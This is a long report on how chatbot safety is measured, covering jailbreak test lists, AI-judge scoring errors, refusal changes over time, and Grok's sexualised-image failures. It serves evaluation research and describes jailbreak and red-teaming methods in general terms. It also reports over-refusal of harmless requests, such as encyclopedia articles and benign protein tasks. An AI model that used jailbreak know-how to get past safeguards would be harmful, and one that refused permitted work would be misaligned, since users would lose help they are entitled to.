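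A fixed list of jailbreaks is the better tool for a developer comparing this month's release with last month's. But when a government is deciding whether a chatbot could help a determined terrorist, a pass on a fixed list alone is close to useless. Testers who adapt their techniques should try to get past the safeguards, and they should report how long they spent whether or not they succeed.

### When developers train against the list

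A fixed list of techniques becomes less useful as a test once developers know what is on it. They can add examples of each technique to the model's training, or teach a filter to recognise them, and the success rate on the list will fall. Some of that drop is real progress, because users can no longer rely on those techniques. It remains unclear how far the protection extends to slight variations or to techniques that are not on the list.

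Suppose a test uses a list of ten jailbreak techniques, each of which works on 30% of requests, and the developer trains the model to resist eight of them completely. The published average success rate falls from 30% to 6%. But a user who knows one of the other two techniques still succeeds 30% of the time, as does a user with an equally effective technique that wasn't on the list.

Blocking the best-known form of a technique may not stop related attacks. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025) describes a well-known role-play attack that no longer worked, but notes that role-play could still work when combined with other techniques. FAR.AI keeps some of its attacks secret, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for the exact test. It also plans to update the leaderboard as attacks and defences change, though every update makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

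Scores on a fixed list may also improve partly because a model is more capable, even if its developer did nothing in particular about safeguards. Conley and Chang cite a 2024 analysis by Ren and colleagues, which found that results on static tests of resistance to attack correlated closely with models' overall capability. The correlation was much weaker for tests where the attack adapts.

An old list of jailbreak techniques is still useful for finding weak products. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard made up of attacks that at least some developers already defend against. It does not treat meeting the standard as proof of security, since developers can prepare for known techniques. But a product that falls short is vulnerable to attacks that some of its competitors already know how to stop.

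## Could the difference lie in the scoring?

Two tests that send the same requests to the same chatbots can get different results if they use different judges to score the responses. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which one jailbreak technique's measured success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With an AI judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so which model looked safer depended on the judge.

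### How each kind of judge goes wrong

A word-matching rule takes little compute and always gives the same result on the same text. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses one that searches the first 500 characters of a reply for words and phrases such as "I'm sorry", "not appropriate" and "decline". This rule would count a sympathetic "I'm sorry to hear that" or an essay on the decline of the Roman Empire as a refusal, and would miss any refusal that came later in the reply. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a similar rule agreed with the majority of human raters on 80% of replies and labelled more replies as refusals than they did.

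These rules worked better on older models. Llama 2 refused in a few stock phrases, but *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) points out that Qwen 3 begins its reasoning with "Okay" whether or not it then refuses.

Human raters can understand an unusual refusal, but they are slow and don't always agree. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people rated the severity of 80 replies from 1 to 5, and pairs of them gave the same score 84.3% of the time on average. Two AI judges matched the people's scores 86.7% of the time. The sample is too small to show that the AI judges were better, but the disagreement among the people shows that human verdicts are an imperfect standard.

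Raters may also be judging different things. GAO's experts asked whether an attack plan would work. Raters in another study counted a reply as harmful if it was an attempt to comply, even if its code would not run. A useless attempt would therefore count as harmful only in the second study.

A high agreement rate can be misleading when most replies fall into one category. If two judges each flagged 90% of replies at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected from chance:

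kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*MHSafeEval* (2026) tested AI models as mental health counsellors. An AI judge agreed with human experts on 78–87% of replies, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33–0.39.

AI judges are now the usual choice for large tests, and their mistakes often lean in one direction. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test about human rights, three of the judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, by about 14 to 1 in one case. Another judge's safety filter stopped it from scoring some replies, disproportionately the bad ones, so leaving those out would make the chatbot look safer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges recognised violent content better than harmful financial advice, and that their verdicts could change when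 the researchers paraphrased or translated a reply.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic results. It checked four specialised AI judges against human labels, using four open models' replies to direct prompts and four jailbreak techniques. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

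The error rate of about half comes from a sample in which another AI judge had already flagged every reply as harmful. This excluded the plain refusals that almost any judge would score correctly, so the rate doesn't apply to all replies. On more ordinary material, the judge in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) agreed with people about refusals 93.8% of the time.

The hard cases still matter, because an attack success rate is a count of flagged replies. By the article's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, about 22%. (The article prints 78% beside that number, but its description of the scores also fits 22%.) False alarms raised the success rates of some techniques more than others. One technique tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before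 Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they were nearly unanimous and still wrong.

### Twelve versions of the same instructions

An AI judge works from written instructions, which testers usually write once and don't revise. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, April 2026) measured how much the wording of these instructions matters. Six models each replied once to 400 HarmBench requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored all the replies 12 times, with different instructions each time.

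All 12 versions defined harm as specific, actionable information that would enable the behaviour in question. In half of them, the judge had to break the reply into separate claims, and in the other half it had to give one overall verdict. Within each half, some versions gave the judge the role of an expert and others did not. Zhang wrote three equivalent wordings of each of these four combinations.

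| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest gap between equivalent wordings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |

The replies were the same each time, so the chatbots' behaviour did not cause the differences in scores. Most of the variation came from rewording the scoring instructions, not from changing the method or the role. One version began "Perform claim-level analysis of AI responses to assess potential harmfulness" and gave DeepSeek V3 a harmful rate of 17.8%. Another began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level" and gave 35.1%. The models' ranking could also change between versions. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than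 Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one version (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower rate under another (15.0% against 16.8%).

Copyright requests caused most of the variation. Their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points across the 12 versions, while no other category's rate moved by more than 5.4. Because copyright made up a quarter of the requests, it could shift the overall rate by almost 10 points, compared with less than 3 for the other six categories combined. Copyright requests were also the least stable when Larsen repeated identical prompts. Whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful is a matter of opinion, so a judge's verdict can vary more. A test limited to chemical and biological weapons would probably have been much steadier, since that category's rate moved by only 4.3 points.

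Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which version was most accurate. The study also had Claude score its own replies, which may have affected Claude's row of the table.

A second experiment used three different judge models. GLM-5 was probably a more lenient judge than Claude, even though its average harmful rate was higher (14.2% against 7.9%). GLM-5 scored only responses to the third wording of each combination, and those wordings had produced the highest rates in the first experiment. Claude's average for the same wordings was about 17%.

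### Do the prompts or the scorers matter more?

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compared how much the scoring and the prompts affect safety test results. They split each of five published safety tests into a prompt set and a scorer, which consists of the judge model and its instructions, scale and pass mark. They then ran all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers scored that same answer.

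Changing the scorer affected the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation, a measure of how far results spread around their average, was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompt sets. Scorers mattered more for eight of the 13 models, and prompts mattered more for the other five. The researchers call the difference suggestive, not conclusive. Either effect is large enough to hide a modest difference between two chatbots.

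One scorer counted nearly any answer as unsafe. It rated 97.4% of the replies to its own prompt set unsafe, while the other four scorers rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same replies unsafe. The scorer with the 12% rate required specific harmful details. Its results also varied least when the prompts changed, but a strict rule that produces low scores leaves less room for variation, and consistent scores can still be wrong.

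The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks whatever the combination, but one model in the middle moved across nine of the 13 ranks. Different tests ranked the models similarly on fraud (average correlation 0.84) but not on privacy (0.29). Many disputed privacy replies explained how a harmful practice works without giving instructions, and the scorers had different rules about whether that was unsafe.

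### When a judge is equally accurate but not equally fair

Using one judge for every chatbot removes differences between judges, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and a chatbot's style may provoke one more than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect on the reported rate with a short formula:

expected rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

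The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags.

In their example, two systems each give harmful replies half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply the following counts for 100 replies from each system.

| | System A | System B |
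|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies flagged | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Reported rate | 46% | 60% |

For system A, the judge misses 12 harmful replies and wrongly flags eight harmless ones, so the total is four too low. For system B, it misses five and wrongly flags 15, so the total is 10 too high. A reader would see a 14-point gap between two equally safe systems, and a larger sample would only make the false difference look more certain. In a similar real case, two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for compliance, an error they rarely made with other models.

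False alarms matter most when failures are rare, as they now are for the best chatbots on direct prompts. If a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 2% will appear to fail 6.7% of the time. Halving the true rate to 1% lowers the reported rate only to about 5.9%, a change most testers would dismiss as noise.

A tester who knows both error rates can reverse the formula:

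true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system B this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, the correct answer. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of replies from each chatbot, including some the judge rated safe. Checking only the flagged replies reveals the false alarms but not the harmful replies the judge missed.

### Why fewer refusals can mean no more harm

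Early safety training mostly taught models either to answer or to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed this for GPT-5. During training, the reward for each reply was its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both scored from 0 to 1, so a dangerous answer earned nothing and a flat refusal earned little. The model could often score best on a risky request by leaving out the dangerous details and helping with the rest, or by suggesting a safer alternative.

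Human reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's replies safe, compared with 85% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. They judged GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, but a controlled experiment that changed only that training also found a large gain in helpfulness, with safety at least as good. The reviewers used their own judgement and did not see OpenAI's content policy, so their ratings do not measure how often replies violated it.

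Counting refusals can give a badly misleading picture of this kind of change. Suppose an old model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and gives harmful help with ten. Its successor refuses 60, gives safe partial answers to 33 and gives harmful help with seven. Harmful replies have fallen from ten to seven, but the refusal rate has also fallen, from 90% to 60%. A tester who treats everything except a refusal as a failure would report that failures had quadrupled, from 10% to 40%.

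Scoring can also err in the opposite direction, because a refusal can itself contain harmful information. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 explained its refusals more fully than the previous model did, and occasionally too fully. In one case it declined to help with a campaign of fake social media posts, but its explanation could have taught the user how platforms detect them. A word-matching rule would count that response as a success for the safeguard.

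One solution is to record the refusal and the content separately. The scoring sheet in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* records whether the reply declines, then whether it supplies all of what the user asked for, part of it, none of it or an alternative. It also records whether the model began to provide the content before refusing. These scores still don't show whether a partial answer is dangerous, since half of a recipe may be harmless or may include the only difficult step.

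The largest developers already measure harm instead of refusal in their main tests. Anthropic reports the share of replies that did not facilitate the harm, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports the share that did not break its content policy. OpenAI has also used this measure in tests it called "refusal evaluations", so a high score in those tests did not necessarily mean that the model had refused.

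### Scoring the old replies again

Scoring methods have to change as chatbots do, but a new method makes old and new results hard to compare. This happened when the Adelaide researchers changed their rule on disclaimers. Anthropic warns that some scores for earlier models differ from those it first published because of "routine evaluation updates". A difference between figures taken from two of its reports may therefore come from the update rather than the models.

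If the tester has kept the full text of the replies, one judge can score both sets. Suppose a tester reports 20% unsafe compliance in March and 12% in June, but switched judges in between. She gives the March replies to the June judge, which scores them at 11%. The total change then divides into two parts:

- change in the measure: 11% − 20% = −9 points
- change in the chatbot: 12% − 11% = +1 point

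The apparent improvement came entirely from the new judge, and the one-point rise may be chance. The June replies are also worth scoring with the March judge. A result near 21% would mean that both judges show the same small rise. A result of 30% would mean that they show different changes in the chatbot, and someone should read the replies they scored differently.

Rescoring uses few resources and works even after the company has withdrawn the old version, because the chatbot doesn't have to answer anything again. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains how to do it with the institute's testing software, which can apply a different scorer to a saved record. But testers who saved only the verdicts can't use this method.

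A shared judge may still score one set of replies more accurately than the other. A judge designed for flat refusals may score the March replies well but misclassify June's longer, partial answers as compliance. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore recommend checking judges against current models' replies, not just once when the test is new. If people label a random sample of replies from each date, the tester can estimate the judge's two error rates for each date and correct both results before comparing them.

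## Do safeguards change over weeks while the product keeps its name?

Within 12 weeks, Copilot went from refusing to write health disinformation to writing it, and Microsoft never explained why. Other chatbots have changed as quickly. Repeated tests can often show that a product's refusals have changed, but finding the cause is much harder, because very different alterations can look the same to a user.

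In the best-known early demonstration, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou sent 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each question plainly and then with a popular role-play jailbreak. The table shows how often the models answered directly.

| Model and prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
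| GPT-4, jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4's two falls are too large to attribute to chance, but GPT-3.5's rise on plain questions amounts to only six more answers and might be due to chance. Chen and colleagues measured how much answers vary by chance on a different task, a set of opinion-poll questions. When they ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% changed.

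The June version of GPT-4 followed users' instructions less often in general, which may explain part of its new resistance to the role-play jailbreak, even if its safeguards were no stronger. When told not to apologise or mention being an AI, the March version complied on 74% of the sensitive questions and the June version on 19%.

Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, mainly because of its results in mathematics and coding. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argues that the mathematics test asked only about prime numbers, so a model that switched from usually guessing "prime" to usually guessing "not prime" would score worse even though it could never tell the two apart. Chen and colleagues later added non-primes and still found a drop, from 84% to 51%. The coding test penalised the June version for adding formatting around its code, even when the code was correct.

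Neither objection affects the sensitive questions. The article's broader argument even makes changes in refusal more plausible. The training that shapes a model's refusals is cheap enough for developers to redo regularly, although they don't repeat the expensive first stage that gives the model its capabilities.

The study is also limited as evidence of change under one name, because Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered side by side through its API. They knew the model had changed, while someone using ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 saw only the name "GPT-4".

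### Three thousand encyclopedia articles every two weeks

Someone has to keep testing to catch changes that companies don't announce. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that did this through the summer of 2025. It used 3,121 English Wikipedia articles on 421 topics. Most of the topics came from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 were subjects heavily censored on the Chinese internet. The researchers used the same version of each article throughout, so later edits couldn't affect the results.

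Every two weeks, AI Watchman sent each article once to GPT-4.1 and to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and told them to repeat the text. It added GPT-5 after its release in August. The DeepSeek model also received the articles in Chinese. Each week, AI Watchman also ran the articles through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags content such as violence or self-harm.

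Repeating an encyclopedia article is harmless, so AI Watchman measures over-refusal. A change in its figures doesn't mean that a chatbot has become better or worse at resisting misuse.

Overall refusal rates were low, at 3.9% for GPT-4.1, 1.2% for GPT-5, and for DeepSeek 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. But rates differed greatly between topics. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the articles on subjects censored in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

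Two changes stood out. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on a topic called "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%, while related topics stayed fairly steady. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later.

These percentages come from very few articles. The researchers aimed for ten per topic, so the Israel result probably reflects about four more refusals, and GPT-5's 20% on abortion was two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". With only one attempt per article, such figures can change a lot by chance. If GPT-4.1 had a constant 40% chance of refusing each of ten articles, the number of refusals would still rise by four or more between two given rounds about 5% of the time. Few topics would have that many borderline articles, but AI Watchman was following 421 topics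 on several models, so a large jump could easily appear somewhere by chance.

GPT-4.1 was also the least consistent model. Over the summer, it refused 173 of the articles in some rounds but repeated them in others, compared with 62 for GPT-5 and seven for DeepSeek in English. A sudden change in DeepSeek's refusals would therefore have been stronger evidence of a change in safeguards than an equally large change in GPT-4.1's.

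The measurement also changed during the summer. GPT-4.1 gave the text's length as the reason for about 70% of its refusals, although it repeated hundreds of long articles. From 15 August, when a model refused an article because of its length, the researchers shortened the article and tried again. The July figures don't include these retries, so they aren't comparable with the later ones. Both Israel figures date from after the change, so it can't explain the rise between them.

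AI Watchman identified refusals by searching for phrases from each model's first round of replies, so it could miss later refusals that were worded differently. GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or an edited version instead of the full text, and AI Watchman didn't count these as refusals.

### What 100 more attempts can settle

To follow up the abortion result, Dai and colleagues sent four articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The last column gives a 95% interval for each refusal rate, the range reasonably compatible with the count.

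| Article | In the regular rounds | Refusals in 100 attempts | Compatible rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 | 80–93% |
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 | 96–100% |
| Skilled worker | Not refused | 0 | 0–4% |
| Anti-abortion movements | Never refused | 75 | 66–82% |

The first row shows that GPT-4.1 normally refused to repeat the article on abortion at the time of the reruns. This rules out the simplest explanation, that it almost always repeated the article and happened to refuse once. In the other 12 attempts, it did not openly refuse but still failed to repeat the text. GPT-4.1 never refused "Skilled worker", a control on an unrelated subject, so it had not simply started refusing everything.

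Tests with one attempt per round had recorded no refusals for the article on anti-abortion movements, but GPT-4.1 was now refusing it three times out of four. A single reply can therefore miss a refusal that most users would get.

The reruns don't directly measure change, though, because nobody had sent these articles 100 times in July, and there are only a few single replies from the earlier period. If GPT-4.1 had been refusing the article on anti-abortion movements 75% of the time all summer, the chance of three rounds in a row without a refusal would have been only 1.6% (0.25³). For the article on abortion, at a constant refusal rate of 88%, the chance of two rounds without a refusal would have been 1.4% (0.12²). In both cases, an increase in the refusal rate is a better explanation than a constant rate.

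This argument is weaker than the percentages make it look, because the researchers noticed the abortion article after looking through thousands of others. GPT-4.1 refused about 120 articles in a typical round. If each had an 88% chance of refusal, one or two would have avoided refusal in two earlier rounds by luck and then looked like new refusals. But luck is less likely to produce several of them on the same topic within a week or so. Dai and colleagues conclude that GPT's refusals on abortion "did likely increase", which seems right for GPT-4.1. They didn't rerun the Israel articles or send any of the abortion articles to GPT-5 again, so those two rises are less certain.

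Repeating queries is expensive for the whole set of articles but cheap for a few. One round of 3,121 articles cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150–210 for GPT-5. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly rounds for a year would cost $11,180–14,300 for the OpenAI and DeepSeek models, and that repeating every query could multiply this by 100. But at the GPT-4.1 price, sending an average article 100 times would cost less than $2. A monitor could afford to do this for every article whose result changes, and for a random sample of unchanged articles at the start, which would supply the missing baseline.

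### Why the political explanation remains a guess

Dai and colleagues point out that the refusals on Israel rose during negotiations over a ceasefire in Gaza, and that Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication on 3 September. They suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to political or legal pressure, but acknowledge that they can only speculate and that random variation or unrelated updates might be responsible. In the article's summary, they make the bolder claim that the system can detect unannounced "changes in company policies".

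The timing is weak evidence that news events caused the refusals. Rounds were two weeks apart and each took about ten days, so the date of any change is uncertain by a couple of weeks. Israel and abortion are in the news in almost any two-week period, and the researchers looked for a relevant event only after seeing the refusals. The evidence would have been more convincing if they had predicted beforehand that refusals would rise on one topic after a particular vote and not on others.

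The details don't clearly support a political explanation either. GPT-5's explanations for its refusals mentioned medical instructions, doses and dangerous procedures. Such explanations don't reliably show why a model refused, but these would fit a stricter rule about medical advice at least as well as a response to the Texas bill. Only GPT-4.1 changed on Israel. A company that wanted to avoid controversy would presumably have started with its newest model, though Dai and colleagues suggest OpenAI may have been trying out a policy on one model first.

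### Telling the causes apart

Once chance and scoring are unlikely explanations, there are five main suspects.

| Possible cause | What testers would expect to see | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Sudden changes on many unrelated tasks | An older dated version still behaves as before |
| Changed filter | Error codes or identical stock refusals, often from several models | The same model answers where the filter is absent |
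| Changed hidden instructions | A change in the app but not through the API | Adding the new instructions to API requests reproduces the change |
| Fix after publicity | Published prompts stop working but similar ones still succeed | The change follows soon after publication and is limited to what testers published |
| Policy decision | Any of these | Company documents or statements |

A company that decides to be stricter about abortion still has to retrain the model, adjust a filter or rewrite the instructions, so a policy decision isn't really an alternative to those explanations. The company might also make any of these changes for reasons unrelated to policy. Outside tests can help identify which change it made, but finding out why requires a document or someone who was there.

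The pattern of changes over time can help identify a new version. *ChatLog* (2023) describes monthly tests of ChatGPT on standard language tasks. Scores shifted noticeably between March and April and between June and July but were stable in between, which suggests two updates rather than a gradual decline. On a reading-comprehension test, the score fell from 58% to 48% between March and April. If refusals change in the same week as unrelated abilities such as reading comprehension, a new model is a likely cause. If only refusals change, a filter or a new instruction becomes more likely, though retraining can also change refusals alone.

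Dated versions allow the cleanest test, because the tester can run the old and new models on the same day with the same judge. But OpenAI kept its early versions available for only a few months, and consumer apps rarely offer them. Testing a filter separately also helps, where the company allows it. OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged no more articles about Israel in September than before, so that filter probably didn't cause GPT-4.1's extra refusals.

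Even OpenAI may not be able to predict every effect of an update. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes the company as acknowledging in July 2023 that GPT-4 had improved on most measures but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

### When the refusal comes from the access route

Swapping models and websites helped Menz and colleagues work out whether a refusal came from a model or the product around it. In a study of biological research, the form of the refusals gives another clue. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 47 protein-design tasks. Each task had three versions, one with a harmless human protein, one with a protein from a dangerous germ, and one with a protein from a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. The researchers sent every prompt five times with the same system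 prompt.

The four Anthropic models refused 44% of the harmless versions, compared with 13% for the other companies' models. After allowing for task and risk level, the odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for an Anthropic model, although with so few models the true figure could be from about 6 to 78. Of Anthropic's 2,223 refusals, 2,218 (99.8%) carried the same reason code, "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the refusals came largely from the access route (the model plus any filters Anthropic places around it) rather than from the model's assessment of each case.

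The 99.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly reflects scoring rules that automatically gave that code to any reply a content filter had blocked. The large number of blocked replies is better evidence. On a separate set of 15 clearly dangerous prompts, every Anthropic refusal was a blocked message, as were the overwhelming majority in a follow-up experiment with different system prompts.

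That follow-up experiment also seems to support the filter explanation, but only partly. Four alternative system prompts changed the overall refusal rates of two Anthropic models by at most 6.7 percentage points, and those of the three other models tested by 27 to 87 points. A filter that ignores the system prompt would produce the Anthropic models' stability. But those models were already refusing all the riskier prompts, so their refusal rates on those could hardly rise. On the harmless prompts, where rates had more room to move, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate ranged from 42% to 62%, so some part of the system was responding to the instructions, at least for harmless requests.

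The strongest evidence of a shared filter may be that Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 made different decisions in only six of 703 matched attempts. They are different models, and even a single model's replies normally vary at the temperature the researchers used, 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same refusal rates as both. A shared filter would explain this more easily than three models independently developing such similar refusal behavior. Opus 4.7 refused far more of the harmless prompts, so either its filter had different settings or the model added refusals of its own.

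Weidener and colleagues didn't test the same model through two access routes, which would have been the direct way to settle the question. Their results still matter to anyone repeating a test, because if a filter produces most of the refusals, a company can change the outcome without releasing a new model. A tester who records only the model's name won't know why the result changed, so the record should also include the access route and the date.

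The AI judges can change as quickly as the chatbots. By 29 May, when the researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 for Applied Scientific Intelligence's online leaderboard, *RefusalBench*, they could no longer use two of their three original judges. The leaderboard includes a warning about this for readers comparing Opus 4.8 with earlier models. The effect may be small in this case, because blocked replies are coded automatically rather than by the judges.

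### Grok after the announced fix

When a company announces that it has fixed a safeguard, outsiders can test whether the product behaves differently after that date. The best-documented recent case is Grok, which in late December 2025 was producing large numbers of sexualised images of real people at the request of users on X, the social network owned by the same company. On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, though Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the separate Grok app remained free. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X announced new restrictions on 14 January to stop Grok undressing real people in images.

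Two groups published figures within weeks. AI Forensics, a European watchdog, examined images that Grok's account had posted publicly on X (*AI-generated Image Abuse*, 2026). Nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, saying that the people shown had not consented. Reuters reported the findings in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gave the full counts.

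| Test | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, Grok's posts on X | 25 December–1 January | 53% of 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing |
| AI Forensics, Grok's posts on X | 13–14 January | Below 10% |
| Reuters, Grok chatbot | 14–16 January | 45 of 55 requests succeeded (82%) |
| Reuters, Grok chatbot | 27–28 January | 29 of 43 requests succeeded (67%) |

The two sets of results seem to conflict because they come from different access routes. The announcement was mainly about public posts on X, where the images became much rarer. Reuters also found that Grok's public account was producing fewer of them. The chatbot still complied with most requests, sometimes after a reporter had said that the person was vulnerable or that the image was meant to degrade them. A test of only one route would have made the fix look either successful or nearly useless.

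The fall on X is the only real before-and-after comparison, and its cause is uncertain. AI Forensics took its second sample on 13 and 14 January, so the announcement on the 14th came too late to explain most of the drop. The company may have already introduced the restrictions, or the drop may have come from limiting requests to paying subscribers. Verified users had accounted for only 22% of the images before 9 January, so that limit excluded the users who had requested most of them.

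AI Forensics also counted images rather than requests. After two weeks of scandal and official investigations, users may have asked for different things. A large drop in sexual requests would have sharply reduced the share of sexualised images even if the safeguard had stayed the same. The figures are therefore good evidence that a smaller share of the images on X were sexualised, but weaker evidence that Grok refused more requests.

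Reuters controlled the requests but has no figure from before the fix. Both rounds took place on or after the day of the announcement, so they show how often the chatbot still complied, not how much the fix helped. The fall from 82% to 67% between the rounds may not reflect a change in the safeguards. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large in either direction would arise about 10% of the time, even if the attempts were independent and the two batches of prompts were equally difficult.

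xAI may also have fixed Grok after publicity. The reporters had contacted the company for comment five days before the second round, and it didn't say whether it had changed anything in between. Some of Grok's failures to produce the requested image may not have been refusals. It failed 24 times across both rounds but called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave a generic error, didn't respond or showed a different person.

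The reporters' comparison with other chatbots is more reliable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests, so safeguards that blocked such requests were clearly feasible in January 2026.

AI Forensics found that users could still make far more explicit images on Grok's own website than on X. Desmarais (2026) reports that an overwhelming majority of the user-generated content in a mid-January analysis showed nudity or sexual activity. This shows that the website allowed such content, but we can't calculate a failure rate from it because the analysis didn't include the requests that Grok refused.

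Other tests of promised safeguards also lack a count of harmful responses from before the safeguards were introduced. In November 2026, a campaign group tested the protections that OpenAI had promised for children using ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that 41% of responses to simulated children were harmful, rising to 82% with simple techniques for getting round the safeguards. This is strong evidence that the protections were inadequate, but it doesn't show how much safer, if at all, they made ChatGPT.

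### Models that learn while people use them

All these changes happened, or may have happened, because a company altered something. Between updates, the numerical weights that determine how a model responds stay the same. A chatbot that remembers a user's name looks it up in stored text. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2026) considers what would happen if models were capable of continual learning, which means adjusting their own weights in response to the people using them. According to the article, this had not yet arrived at scale for the most advanced models and was probably still some way off.

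One of its examples is a coding assistant that learns from whether users are satisfied. When it refuses a request about a security weakness, some users reply that they are professionals testing their own systems. Most are telling the truth and are pleased when the assistant helps. Over thousands of conversations it learns to give in more easily, and it gradually stops refusing requests that it refused in tests before its release. This happens without anyone attacking the model or deciding to relax its rules. The same weights hold its safety training and its other skills, so the developer can't just lock the safety part and let the rest learn.

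Gradual change would be harder to detect than the sudden changes of 2023 and 2025. If a model failed on 2% of harmful requests at release and the rate rose by a quarter of a percentage point every week, the expected number of failures in a weekly test of 200 prompts would be 4 at release, 4.5 a week later and 30 after a year. The first week's increase would be indistinguishable from noise. A tester who compared each week only with the one before might never notice the rise, but comparison with the original result would eventually reveal it.

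The article suggests setting a limit on how far a model may move from the state in which it was tested, and retesting it whenever it passes that limit. It also suggests logging what the model has learned, which would make the cause of a change easier to trace. But frequent testing can be a problem if the model learns from every conversation, because it also learns from the tests. It might become more cautious with prompts that resemble a test while becoming less cautious with other prompts.

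## Do newer models do better on the same test?

Published comparisons that send the same requests to old and new models have found that the newer ones sometimes do better and sometimes do worse, in some cases on the same test. People expect safeguards to improve because developers have had more time to find and fix weaknesses. A better score can exaggerate the improvement, however, because developers learn which prompts are in a test and because those prompts become too easy for newer models.

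### The same 726 prompts for two generations

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports one of the largest comparisons. Twenty-six experienced red teamers wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half were text only, and the other half made the same requests with the help of an image. All used a jailbreak technique, most often role-play. The researchers, who work for the data company Appen, sent each prompt once through an API to four models and later to their successors. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written a response, scored its harmfulness from 1 to 5, giving 82,256 ratings in total.

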